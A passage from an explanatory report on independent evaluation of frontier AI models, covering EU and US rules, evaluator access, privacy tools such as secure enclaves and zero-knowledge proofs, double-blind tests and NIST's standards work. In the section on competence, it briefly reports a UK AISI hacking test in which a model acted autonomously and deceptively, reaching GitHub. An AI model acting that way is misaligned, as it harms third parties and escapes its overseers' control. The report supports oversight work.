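Charnock and colleagues match these to their own levels, with AL1 as best practice, AL2 as the state of the art and AL3 as the more innovative option. They derive AL1 partly from the Code's rules on monitoring after release, which give evaluators the model version with the fewest safeguards and access to its chain of thought. They reason that giving evaluators the same access before release would be about as risky and costly as doing so afterward. The Commission hasn't endorsed this interpretation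 in the Code, and Charnock and colleagues accept that others may read the Code differently.

The Code is more specific about time, describing at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and methods of evaluation. None of the evaluations in the table above lasted that long. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra took three working weeks, and METR's work on GPT-5 also took three weeks, though METR first got access four weeks before release. This doesn't prove that any developer broke its promise, because the 20-day figure covers only most risks and methods, and a developer may rely on other evaluators to meet it. Signatories can also do without independent evaluators if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified.

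The AI Act itself gives the European Commission stronger powers. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model and appoint independent experts to help. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing these rules. They give no rights to universities or non-profits that the Commission hasn't appointed.

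As signed in September 2025, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used none could comply by saying so, and the law doesn't specify how much access evaluators should get.

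New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state's law requires an outside audit, even for the developer of a model that can break into a company network. New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, requires a yearly independent audit when an employer uses even a simple automated tool to screen job applicants.

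### Cost, delay and competence

Outside evaluation takes up developers' staff time. Staff have to negotiate the contract, prepare special versions of the model, answer questions and supervise access, and the people who can do this usually have other urgent work before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with evaluators and using standard terms instead of negotiating each time. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, already publishes one set of terms, AEF-1, which gives minimum conditions for outside evaluations. SecureBio checked its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra against these conditions.

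Auditing also costs more at higher assurance levels. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that if only some companies pay for audits, careful developers will bear a cost that their rivals avoid. They see this as a reason for wide participation, and argue that customers, insurers and government buyers could make audits worth paying for.

Delay is a more serious problem for developers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days apart. Waiting 20 business days, or four weeks, between finishing a model and releasing it would have taken up more than a third of that time.

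Evaluators can start earlier, while the developer is still finishing the model, but then they may test something that differs from what customers get. SecureBio handled this by starting with early versions, giving OpenAI preliminary results within the week, and receiving updated versions 11 days before the launch. Deeper access may also help evaluators who can't get more time. In Miller's true-or-false example, using token probabilities cut the variance to a third, so an evaluator would need a third as many questions for the same precision. Extra documents help less on a short job, because evaluators don't have time to read them.

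Developers can also reasonably ask whether an evaluator is competent. A bad test might delay a safe model or reassure people about a dangerous one, and even experienced teams make mistakes, as the setup error in Zero Energy shows. Testing can also cause harm directly. UK AISI describes a hacking test, run with internet access and without filters, in which a model acted autonomously and deceptively, with real-world effects. The model had accessed GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the institute had to notify the site.

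Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, modelled on the one that supervises financial auditors in the United States. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to developers, and standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Accreditation would take time to set up, and strict requirements could leave too few auditors for the number of new models. In the meantime, developers can improve the quality of evaluations by giving evaluators more time, since some of the shallow results they might complain about come from allowing a week or less.

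## Can a developer give deep access without losing its secrets?

Developers limit evaluators' access partly because of cost and delay, but also because deep access can expose the developer's secrets. Testing can also reveal the evaluator's secrets to the developer. Several tools now let each side use the other's material without holding a copy, but each tool addresses only some of the risks.

### Five separate risks

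The first risk is theft of the weights. The developer can't get stolen copies back, just as it can't after an open-weight release. The obvious protection is to keep the weights on computers the developer controls.

Trade secrets can leak even if the weights do not. These secrets include the model's architecture (the number and size of its layers and how they connect), the training methods and the way the system searches for a good answer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A competitor who learned a year's worth of such improvements would save a lot of money. Researchers have shown that token probabilities can reveal architectural details, such as how many numbers the model passes from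 one layer to the next. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how between them. To protect trade secrets, a developer has to limit what comes out of an analysis and what people may repeat.

An evaluator might also misuse a model that has no safeguards, for example by asking it for help with a cyberattack. Securing the weights doesn't prevent this, because the evaluator has permission to use the model. The developer has to choose evaluators carefully and keep records of what they do.

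Training data may include customers' conversations or private posts. Sharing these is a security risk, and privacy law may forbid it even when the outside evaluator is trustworthy. The evaluator can sometimes still get an answer about the data without reading it.

The last risk is that the evaluator's test questions leak. When an evaluator tests a closed model through an API, the developer receives every question in readable form, and a copy could end up in the training data for its next model. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, rather than the fully private one. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons may also contain information that a government wants to keep secret.

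Bucknall and colleagues define the two-sided problem with sets. Let *P*(D) be what the developer wants to keep private and *R*(E) what the evaluator needs, with *P*(E) and *R*(D) for the reverse. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem if

*P*(D) ∩ *R*(E) ≠ ∅ and *P*(E) ∩ *R*(D) ≠ ∅,

which means that each needs something the other wants to hide. The pharmacy's evaluator needs the model, and the model's supplier may want to see the questions to check that they are fair. A contract leaves both overlaps in place and punishes anyone who abuses them. The technical tools try to shrink what each side needs to see. For example, an evaluator may need the results of fine-tuning but not the weights.

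### An interface in front of the model

With structured access, the evaluator sends a request such as "train the model on these 50 examples, then run this benchmark". The developer's software checks that this kind of request is allowed, runs it on the developer's own servers and returns the result. Casper and colleagues give OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 as an early example. Customers could change the model's weights by training it on their own examples, without seeing the weights.

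It is hard to decide which results are safe to return. Casper and colleagues think that showing an auditor a few of the weights would do little harm, but other numbers may let the auditor reconstruct the model. Suppose the interface reports that an activation is 0.5 and that its product with a certain weight is 0.15. The weight must be 0.15/0.5, or 0.3, and a program can do the same for every other weight. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes when a developer thinks a request goes too far.

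The evaluator has to trust the developer to run the analysis on the right model and report the result honestly. The developer also sees the evaluator's questions. The model's size isn't much of an obstacle, since the model stays on the computers that normally run it. Casper and colleagues don't report a measured cost, but most of it is probably engineering, because they describe building a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface as an open research problem.

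### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anybody check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. An employee of the cloud company who opened the machine would find only scrambled data.

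The enclave also has to show what software it is running. As each layer of software loads, the system calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code does. The chip signs these fingerprints in a report called an attestation. The developer and the evaluator each compare the report with the fingerprints of software they have approved, and send their secrets only if all the fingerprints match.

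A fingerprint is useful only if people know which code it belongs to. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal arrangement, in which the source code is public and anyone who builds the software from it gets an identical copy with the same fingerprint. Users still have to trust the lowest layers of software, which the chip maker keeps secret. They also have to assume that the chip maker and the cloud company won't collude against them.

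In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, in an Amazon enclave. Amazon's enclaves worked only with ordinary processors, not the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run language models.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
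| Four processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

Using the enclave made the test 2.2 times as expensive, and running without a GPU multiplied the cost by another 22. If each of the pharmacy's 500 questions got a 200-token answer, the test would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU.

The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory, storing each weight in four bits. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, while the version on the GPU scored 58.9%. The enclave accounts for little of that gap, since the compressed model scored only 52.6% outside it. But an evaluator who has to compress a model isn't testing quite the same model that customers use.

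Newer NVIDIA chips can run enclaves on a GPU. Trask and colleagues report a computing overhead of under 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than measuring it. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues expected a finished GPU version of their system to have an overhead of perhaps five times. Anyone planning a large evaluation should measure the overhead first.

Today, a developer may change its model after outside evaluators test it, and enclaves can help with this problem too. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the attestation links a benchmark result to the fingerprint of the tested model. A customer can later check that the chatbot answering a question has the same fingerprint.

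Companies already use enclaves to protect customers' prompts. Microsoft's Azure runs a language model in one and publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing a similar service. The enclave is one part of the system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also includes encrypting prompts before they arrive, protecting the weights in the GPU's memory and keeping the answers encrypted until they reach the right person.

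Researchers have broken enclaves too. Schnabl and colleagues cite several kinds of attack, including side channels, in which an attacker works out secrets from indirect signs such as timing. An evaluator could run the same test on chips from several manufacturers, so that the result would be false only if all of them failed. But this would make the secrets less safe, because a flaw in any one chip could expose them.

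Companies that run enclaves may also have problems outside them. In 2026 the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone using them. Andrew Miller writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) that OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. We can't tell from this whether an enclave leaked, whether something around it did, or whether Phala was at fault at all.

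### Sending the code to the model

PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined, lets evaluators write their own analyses instead of choosing from the fixed set an interface offers. The owner puts the real model or dataset on a server and gives the evaluator a mock version with the same format but invented contents. The evaluator writes a program that works on the mock and submits it to the owner for review. If the owner approves the program, the server runs it on the real model or dataset and returns only the result.

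This suits personal data well. For example, an evaluator could learn how many of the pharmacy's past conversations mention blood thinners without reading any of them.

The owner has to trust its reviewers to notice what a program does. A program described as calculating an average could hide a customer's name in the decimal places. Limiting the size of the result makes it much harder to steal the weights, since eight billion weights at 16 bits each take 16 gigabytes, while 500 test scores fit into a few kilobytes. But the limit does little to protect trade secrets, because the number of layers in a model fits into a single byte.

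The evaluator has to trust the owner to run the approved program on the real model, unless the server is an enclave. The most advanced model known to have been tested with PySyft in an enclave is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose size Google hasn't published. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, not the cost of computing, though they don't say how many hours that work took.

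### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in a chip maker with mathematics. The developer first publishes a commitment,

*C* = commit(*W*, *r*),

where *W* is the list of weights and *r* is a random number. The commitment reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the developer can't later find different weights that match it. The developer then runs the model on the test, gets a score *s*, and computes a proof of this statement: there are some *W* and *r* that match *C*, and the model with weights *W* scores *s* on these questions. Anybody can check the proof without seeing *W*.

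Both sides still have to trust the software and the cryptography. Someone also has to check that the committed model is the one customers use, since a developer could commit to a safer model and sell another. The proof doesn't hide the evaluator's questions from the developer, who needs them to run the test. Most of these systems also reveal the model's architecture, because the person checking the proof has to know which calculation it describes.

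The calculations are also very slow. Schnabl and colleagues describe one system for language models and other AI as "orders of magnitude slower" than their enclave. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo built a faster one, zkLLM, which could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in just under 15 minutes. At that rate, proving 500 answers one after another would take about five days. Charnock and colleagues think both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale.

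### Rooms, contracts and vetted staff

A developer can also invite the evaluator to work in a secure room at its offices, on the developer's computers, with full white-box access. The evaluator leaves without a copy of anything. This works for a model of any size and lets the evaluator follow up a surprising result at once. Casper and colleagues compare it to the inspection of nuclear sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries for that work.

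Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use for such visits. Companies screen visitors, escort them, give them accounts that expire automatically, and log every file they open. Visitors see only what their task requires and can't connect their own devices to a wireless network. Developers already do some of this, and one METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring software.

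Financial auditing is a closer comparison than nuclear inspection because auditors routinely read the private records of competing companies. Their contracts include confidentiality clauses, and their firms train them to handle sensitive information. In the United States, auditors of public companies must also follow common standards and legal rules on conflicts of interest. AI evaluators can sign the same kind of contract, but no comparable law or regulator backs it. Casper and colleagues doubt that contracts alone would make outside evaluators as careful as employees. But they also point out that employees may be the greater danger to trade secrets, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

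### A secret model and secret questions

In August 2026 Google announced a test in which both sides had secrets to protect. AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI verification, evaluated the model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite using questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that Google had previously protected outsiders' questions with contracts and a promise not to log them.

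Trask and colleagues describe the new procedure, which uses PySyft inside an enclave:

1. One side starts the enclave. Here it was a Google Cloud machine with a single NVIDIA H100 GPU. Whoever starts the enclave can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
2. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprints and checks them.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions first.
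4. The developer uploads the encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the encrypted questions and the test code.
5. Each side reads the other's code, with the secret parts blacked out. PySyft's software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. Adding two lists of numbers is allowed, for example, but opening a network connection isn't.
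6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results. AVERI decrypted the answers, and its staff marked them.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test on the same model with its own secret questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that neither evaluator could see the weights and Google could not see the questions or answers. An earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's institute, described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side had secrets at stake.

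The Google test still required more trust than the term "double-blind" implies. Google couldn't rewrite all of its proprietary code to use functions from the approved list, so AVERI could not fully inspect that code or have the software check it. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an exact match, and Google's services sign and verify the attestation. Enclaves are supposed to protect users from the cloud company, which in this test was also the developer being tested.

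The procedure therefore protects well against an honest company logging the questions by accident, but less well against one determined to cheat. Many Google and OpenMined employees helped write the paper, which discloses these weaknesses but doesn't report the model's scores.

Keeping an evaluator's questions secret also creates a risk for the developer. If Google can't read the questions, it can't notice an evaluator using the model to plan an attack. The risk is small for a model with its normal safeguards but much larger for a version without them. The developer has to rely more on vetting evaluators as the enclave gets better at hiding their questions.

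### NIST's agreement with OpenMined

On 27 March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement between NIST's testing centre and OpenMined. They will study how to use PySyft and its successors to run evaluations when the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential. NIST plans to use the findings in voluntary standards and advice, including on how to measure whether AI makes workers more productive. Studies like that may need company records that no employer would publish.

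No results from the agreement appear to be public yet. The Google test used the same software, but the paper about it lists no NIST authors, so the test shouldn't count as a result of the agreement.

### White-box analyses that don't fit yet

The Google test protected both sides' secrets, but it was a black-box test in which AVERI only sent questions and read answers. An enclave could in principle run any white-box analysis, since it contains the whole model, but memory is a serious limit.

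An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, it can hold a model with 40 billion weights, with no room left for activations. Fine-tuning all the weights takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the computer also has to store gradients and running averages, so the largest model that fits has about five billion weights. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need much less memory. A model with a trillion weights would need 25 H100s just to hold it. Trask and colleagues name enclaves spread over many machines as their next step, so full fine-tuning of the largest models in an enclave is still some way off.

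Restricted tools also work better when the results are small. Fine-tuning suits them well, because the evaluator usually needs only the scores before and after. The same goes for a probe, if the evaluator wants to know only how accurate it is. Sparse autoencoders are harder to accommodate, since evaluators train them on huge numbers of activations and then read through the features. Tracing a model's internal circuits has the same difficulty. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers have a reason to keep activations private if someone could use them to reconstruct the model. Several activation-reading tools added little in the experiments on open-weight models, so losing them may matter less than losing fine-tuning.

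### Can an auditor still explore?

Restricted queries work best when the auditor already knows what to ask. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a tool that reports whether a dataset contains a particular item. It could help auditors find copyright violations, but they think it is probably not enough for finding all the harmful material in the data.

Mock versions don't solve this, because they help an auditor find errors in a program but don't reproduce the real model's unexpected behavior. When the auditor finds something unexpected in the real model, they have to write another program and wait for approval. If each approval takes two working days, an auditor with 20 working days gets at most ten rounds. Enclaves can add to the wait because all the parties have to be online at the same time, as Charnock and colleagues note.

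An interface that returns only a narrow result, such as a score, can also hide useful evidence. In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, the best clue to one hidden behaviour was the users that the model invented, which a score alone would not have shown.

A secure room at the developer's offices is better for open-ended work than any of the remote tools, but questions typed into the developer's computers are no longer secret. An evaluator could explore there with questions it is willing to reveal, then run its secret questions in an enclave.

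## How can evaluation research be coordinated with NIST?

The agreement with OpenMined is one of several ways for outsiders to work with NIST on evaluation. NIST can study how to measure something, publish a draft method, ask developers, evaluators and buyers what is wrong with it, and revise it until enough of them are willing to use it, but it can't order a developer to run a test or give an evaluator access. NIST traces its work on measuring AI to the late 1960s, when it began evaluating systems that identify fingerprints.

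### From a public draft to a voluntary standard

NIST publishes voluntary guidelines, including some in its AI 800 series on evaluation. They often begin with NIST's own research. For example, its staff tried mixed models on real benchmark results for AI 800-3. Staff first publish the guidelines as an "initial public draft" and take comments for two or three months. NIST then publishes the final version itself and can update it later.

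Developing a standard is a longer process. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) uses the usual international definition of a standard: a document that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use and that a recognised body has approved by consensus. For AI, the main recognised bodies are private or international organisations outside NIST.

In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to give standards bodies a better starting point, which it calls a "zero draft". Under the process described in NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), NIST collects public input, writes as thorough a draft as it can and asks for comments. It then submits the result to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. INCITS/AI can propose the draft to SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the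 international standards organisations ISO and IEC. If SC 42 takes it up, national delegations negotiate the final text. NIST expects to have no more influence at that stage than a typical contributor, and doesn't plan to maintain the document.

The finished standard is still voluntary, but it gains force when a buyer writes it into a contract or a regulator refers to it. For instance, the pharmacy could refuse to buy a chatbot unless the supplier reports its tests in the standard form.

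### Ways to take part

Researchers and companies can work with NIST under a private agreement or respond to its public drafts. The table shows what each side gets.

| Route | Who uses it | What NIST gets | What the participant gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Developers, foreign institutes, federal agencies | From developers, access to models before and after release and permission to attack them | For developers, confidential results that help them improve safeguards |
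| Research agreement | Companies, non-profits, universities | Private benchmarks and company data on how AI is spreading | Joint research, and benchmarks that NIST's centre has improved |
| AI Consortium | More than 290 organisations | Members' practical experience | A part in joint work under a shared agreement |
| Public comment | Anyone | Criticism and evidence | A chance to change the text |
| Zero draft | Anyone | Material for a proposed standard | Influence before the standards committees start |

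NIST (2026) described the private agreements in slides for its advisory committee in March. A developer that signs a memorandum waives its terms of service so that government testers can jailbreak the model (get past its safeguards) and look for security flaws. NIST's centre had signed agreements with five developers by May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic.

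The results may reach other government agencies. NIST's centre chairs a task force called TRAINS, whose members include the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health, and the departments of energy, defence and homeland security. One of its goals is to pass findings to national security officials. The centre also has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the US government. NIST says this memorandum will support evaluation when the government chooses AI for USAi, its service for federal agencies.

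Research agreements suit organisations that have a test or data to offer but no model. NIST's partners include METR, SecureBio, Scale AI, RAND, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Illinois. Most organisations in the AI Consortium are much less prominent, and a shared agreement saves them from each negotiating their own. NIST said in March that it planned to "re-envision" the consortium, so groups that want to join should check the current terms.

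Submitting public comments to NIST requires no agreement. NIST received about 400 responses when it asked how to secure AI agents. Commenters shouldn't include secrets, because their comments may not stay private. Comments on zero drafts become part of the public record, and NIST warned that comments on its benchmark guide might be subject to disclosure, although it didn't plan to publish them. NIST (2025) says it may acknowledge significant contributions to a zero draft in the final document.

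### The benchmark guide, AI 800-2

NIST released the draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026 for technical staff who run automated benchmarks. The draft's practices fall into three groups: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

Following the draft, the pharmacy would first write down what it wants to know, such as how often the chatbot misses a dangerous combination of medicines. It would then look for a benchmark that measures this and fix the protocol (the questions, prompts, number of tries and marking rules). The draft's principles for the protocol are comparability between models, resemblance to real use, cost control and "performance optimisation", NIST's term for elicitation. After running the test and checking for bugs, the pharmacy would calculate the uncertainty, share the details and claim only what the results support. The draft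 also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each question, which would allow paired comparisons like the one that showed the rival chatbot was probably better.

Outside researchers can bring their findings to NIST by commenting on its drafts. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) uses results from more than 500 benchmark runs the researchers had already done on 14 models to suggest changes to the draft, practice by practice. It objects mainly to the draft's focus on accuracy, and asks NIST to add reliability to the principles for designing a protocol.

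Suppose two agents each complete about 70 of 100 tasks in a single run. One always fails the same 30, while the other has a 70% chance of completing each task. A company can give the first agent's 30 failed tasks to a person, but it can't tell in advance which tasks the second will fail. Running each task five times separates the two agents. The first succeeds all five times on 70 tasks, and the second on only about 17, because 0.7⁵ is about 0.17. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times for this reason. They also recommend rewording instructions, simulating faults such as a server that doesn't respond, and asking agents how confident they are.

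Five runs cost about five times as much as one. That is a fair objection to requiring them in general, since NIST recommends automated benchmarks partly to organisations with little money. An evaluator could compromise by repeating only a random sample of the tasks.

The researchers also warn in their comment that an agent that is confident and right will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When they removed known marking errors from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, almost every agent's predictability score improved. They call their findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks. NIST doesn't plan to publish the comments, so outsiders will have to compare the draft with later versions to see which suggestions NIST accepted.

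### Monitoring after release, AI 800-4

In Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, NIST published what it had learned about watching AI systems in use. The centre held three workshops in April and May 2025, the largest of them with the AI Consortium. About 200 outside experts attended, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. The researchers also read 87 papers, and two of them sorted the participants' remarks by theme. They arrived at six kinds of monitoring:

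| Kind | Question | Example for the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Checking whether an update made the advice worse |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Recording delays and failed requests |
| Human factors | Is it clear and of high quality for its users? | Finding out whether customers understand the warnings |
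| Security | Does it withstand attacks and misuse? | Looking for attempts to get dangerous doses |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Checking how it stores health information |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? | Studying whether customers stop asking pharmacists |

The categories are useful as a checklist. A company that records every server failure may never have asked whether its customers understand the chatbot.

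AI 800-4 mostly lists unsolved problems, and the pharmacy couldn't use it as a guide to monitoring its chatbot. Some of the problems are technical, such as noticing gradual changes in performance or collecting logs from systems spread over many computers. Others concern responsibility, including who should monitor, how often, and how much a person should check. Practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. Researchers can therefore use the report to identify studies that NIST would find useful.

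### Building a test to order, AI 200-2

NIST doesn't believe that any single test could measure all of AI, and says it lacks the capacity to address every use itself. In August 2026 it released a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, intended to help organisations build their own assessments. The name comes from TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) and from contests such as the decathlon. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets its users' needs. A pharmacy's chatbot could pass verification but fail validation if the specification left out elderly customers.

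The method has four stages. Corporate Compliance Insights calls the first two "articulate and organize" and "define and construct". An organisation starts with its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them. It then decides what to measure, how to measure it and what the evidence means.

The resulting assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, consists of "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. If the pharmacy's objective is to prevent harm from combining medicines, one event might be a benchmark and another a trial with customers, and the tools might include a marking program and a questionnaire. Both events could produce data for a block on whether the advice is correct, but only the trial could show whether customers understand it.

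ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents the framework as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. This flexibility means that two pharmacies could follow the same four stages and get results that nobody can compare. It also leaves the difficult choices to organisations that may have little experience of testing. But Corporate Compliance Insights warns that once an established framework turns into a set of checkboxes, an organisation can become good at showing that it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk. The comment period for the NIST framework closed on 6 October.

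### The uplift draft, SP 2400-801

NIST is taking comments on the newest of these drafts, the November guide to uplift studies, until 22 February. Researchers who have run such studies can tell NIST which remedies for the usual problems worked and what resources they required. A comment with figures, such as how many participants admitted to cheating after being offered an amnesty, would be more useful than a general call for rigour.

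### Testing models on data they haven't seen

NIST also runs tests through the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which its Technology Test and Evaluation Division launched in July 2026 to reduce the contamination that makes public benchmarks hard to trust. According to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), participants can contribute either data or a model. Data providers supply an original dataset that others can't get, along with a task to perform on it, and learn how leading models do. Model providers learn how their model compares with others on the same data. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment so that developers can't train on the questions.

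NIST's testbed programme began with three tests and results from one model, which is too little for a ranking. Bennet (2026), in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, reports that all three tests involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. In the first of four phases, NIST will accept very few additional tests and models while it works out its procedures. It eventually wants hundreds of tests, full automation and enough security for sensitive but unclassified government data. A public leaderboard will show the uncertainty beside each score, which most published benchmarks don't.

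Even with secret data, if a developer submits many versions of a model and keeps whichever scores best, the score will partly reflect luck on those particular questions. Limiting the number of submissions would help. Developers also have to be willing to submit their models, and the owners of the best closed models worry most about theft.

Scale AI, which builds tests for businesses and governments, produced a chemistry benchmark called DualChem through a research agreement with NIST's centre. It announced the partnership in February 2025 and published the benchmark in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject and Scale supplied the capacity to build the test. Experts put together 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning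 the answers could help with either a legitimate project or a harmful one. Scale keeps the data private so that models can't learn the answers.

Scale tested about 30 models. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error on that top score is about 3.8 points either way by the usual formula. The models judged the danger of a question quite differently from the experts, and usually answered even when they had recognised a possible harmful use. The researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected one.

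A Scale researcher told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. The benchmark shows only what a model can and will explain, so measuring that uplift still requires an uplift study. Scale hopes to build similar tests in other fields, and it has a commercial interest in doing so.

### An example, from first comment to proposed standard

Suppose in January 2026 a university group develops a new way to measure train-test overlap, the share of a benchmark's questions that also appear in a model's training data. The method catches paraphrases that a search for matching words would miss, and the group wants evaluators everywhere to use it.

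Before approaching NIST, the group should find out how often the method is wrong. It can do this on models with public training data, or by hiding paraphrased questions in the data for a small model that it trains itself. Let *s* be the share of overlapping questions that the method catches, and *e* the share of clean questions that it flags by mistake. If the true overlap is *o*, the share it flags will be

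*f* = *so* + *e*(1 − *o*), so *o* = (*f* − *e*)/(*s* − *e*).

For example, suppose the method catches 80% of overlapping questions and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If it flags 60 of the pharmacy's 500 questions, *f* is 0.12, and the true overlap is about 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%, which is about 47 questions. Of the 60 flagged questions, about 37 really overlap and 23 are false alarms. It is much easier for a measurement agency to recommend a method when these error rates are reported with it.

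The group's first opportunity is to comment on AI 800-2 by 31 March. As the Princeton researchers did, it should tie its suggestion to a particular practice, in this case the one on selecting benchmarks. NIST asked commenters which practices are already established and which are only emerging, and the group should admit that its own is emerging. Hugging Face (2025), the company behind the model-sharing website, has already urged NIST to include contamination in its work on testing standards, so the subject wouldn't be new to NIST.

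The group then needs evidence from commercial models. It could join the consortium or seek a research agreement, which might lead to work with private benchmarks. Training data are harder to get. NIST's slides don't list them among what it receives from developers, so the group would probably have to persuade a developer to run its program and return only the overlap figure.

AITE could provide an independent check from July. The group would write new questions that match an old public benchmark in subject and difficulty, and offer them to AITE as a data provider. If a model scores 80% on the old questions and 72% on the new ones, contamination may explain the gap. If the models with the most measured overlap also have the largest gaps, that would support the method. But the group may have to wait, because AITE is accepting few new tests and its first tests are about images.

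NIST's zero draft on testing is the route to a standard. NIST asked for comments on the outline by September 2025 but said it would consider later ones for subsequent versions. According to the outline, NIST considers testing methods too changeable for detailed technical rules, so the main text will be a general framework and an appendix will summarize current methods. The group should therefore suggest a general provision for the main text that evaluators report what they know about overlap and how they measured it, and submit a short description of its own method for the appendix.

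NIST may accept either, both or neither. If the provision stays in the draft, INCITS/AI has to decide whether to propose the draft internationally, and SC 42 has to decide whether to work on it. Delegates from other countries can then rewrite or delete the passage. The group can't rely on NIST to defend the passage, so a member of the group should take part in the committee's work. If the group succeeds, the most likely result is a one-sentence instruction to report overlap, with the group's method given as one way to do it. To make the method itself a standard, somebody would have to propose a separate, more technical project.

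### What the documents say about access

NIST has negotiated deep access for its own testers, but its guidance includes much less about what access other evaluators should get. The documents mostly treat missing information as a constraint evaluators must accept. In the outline for the testing standard, NIST notes that training data may be wholly or partly unavailable, or too extensive to review. Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of information about data, model components and incidents among the obstacles to several kinds of monitoring.

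The templates for documenting models and data would give evaluators more information about the context around a model, and the work with OpenMined may make it easier to share a confidential model. Neither project specifies how much access an evaluator should have.

NIST's questions to commenters on AI 800-2 and AI 200-2 don't mention access either. This is understandable for a guide to benchmarks, since anyone who can send queries can run a benchmark. But the AI 800-2 draft also covers performance optimisation, where two evaluators following the same guide can reach different conclusions if one has more access or time.

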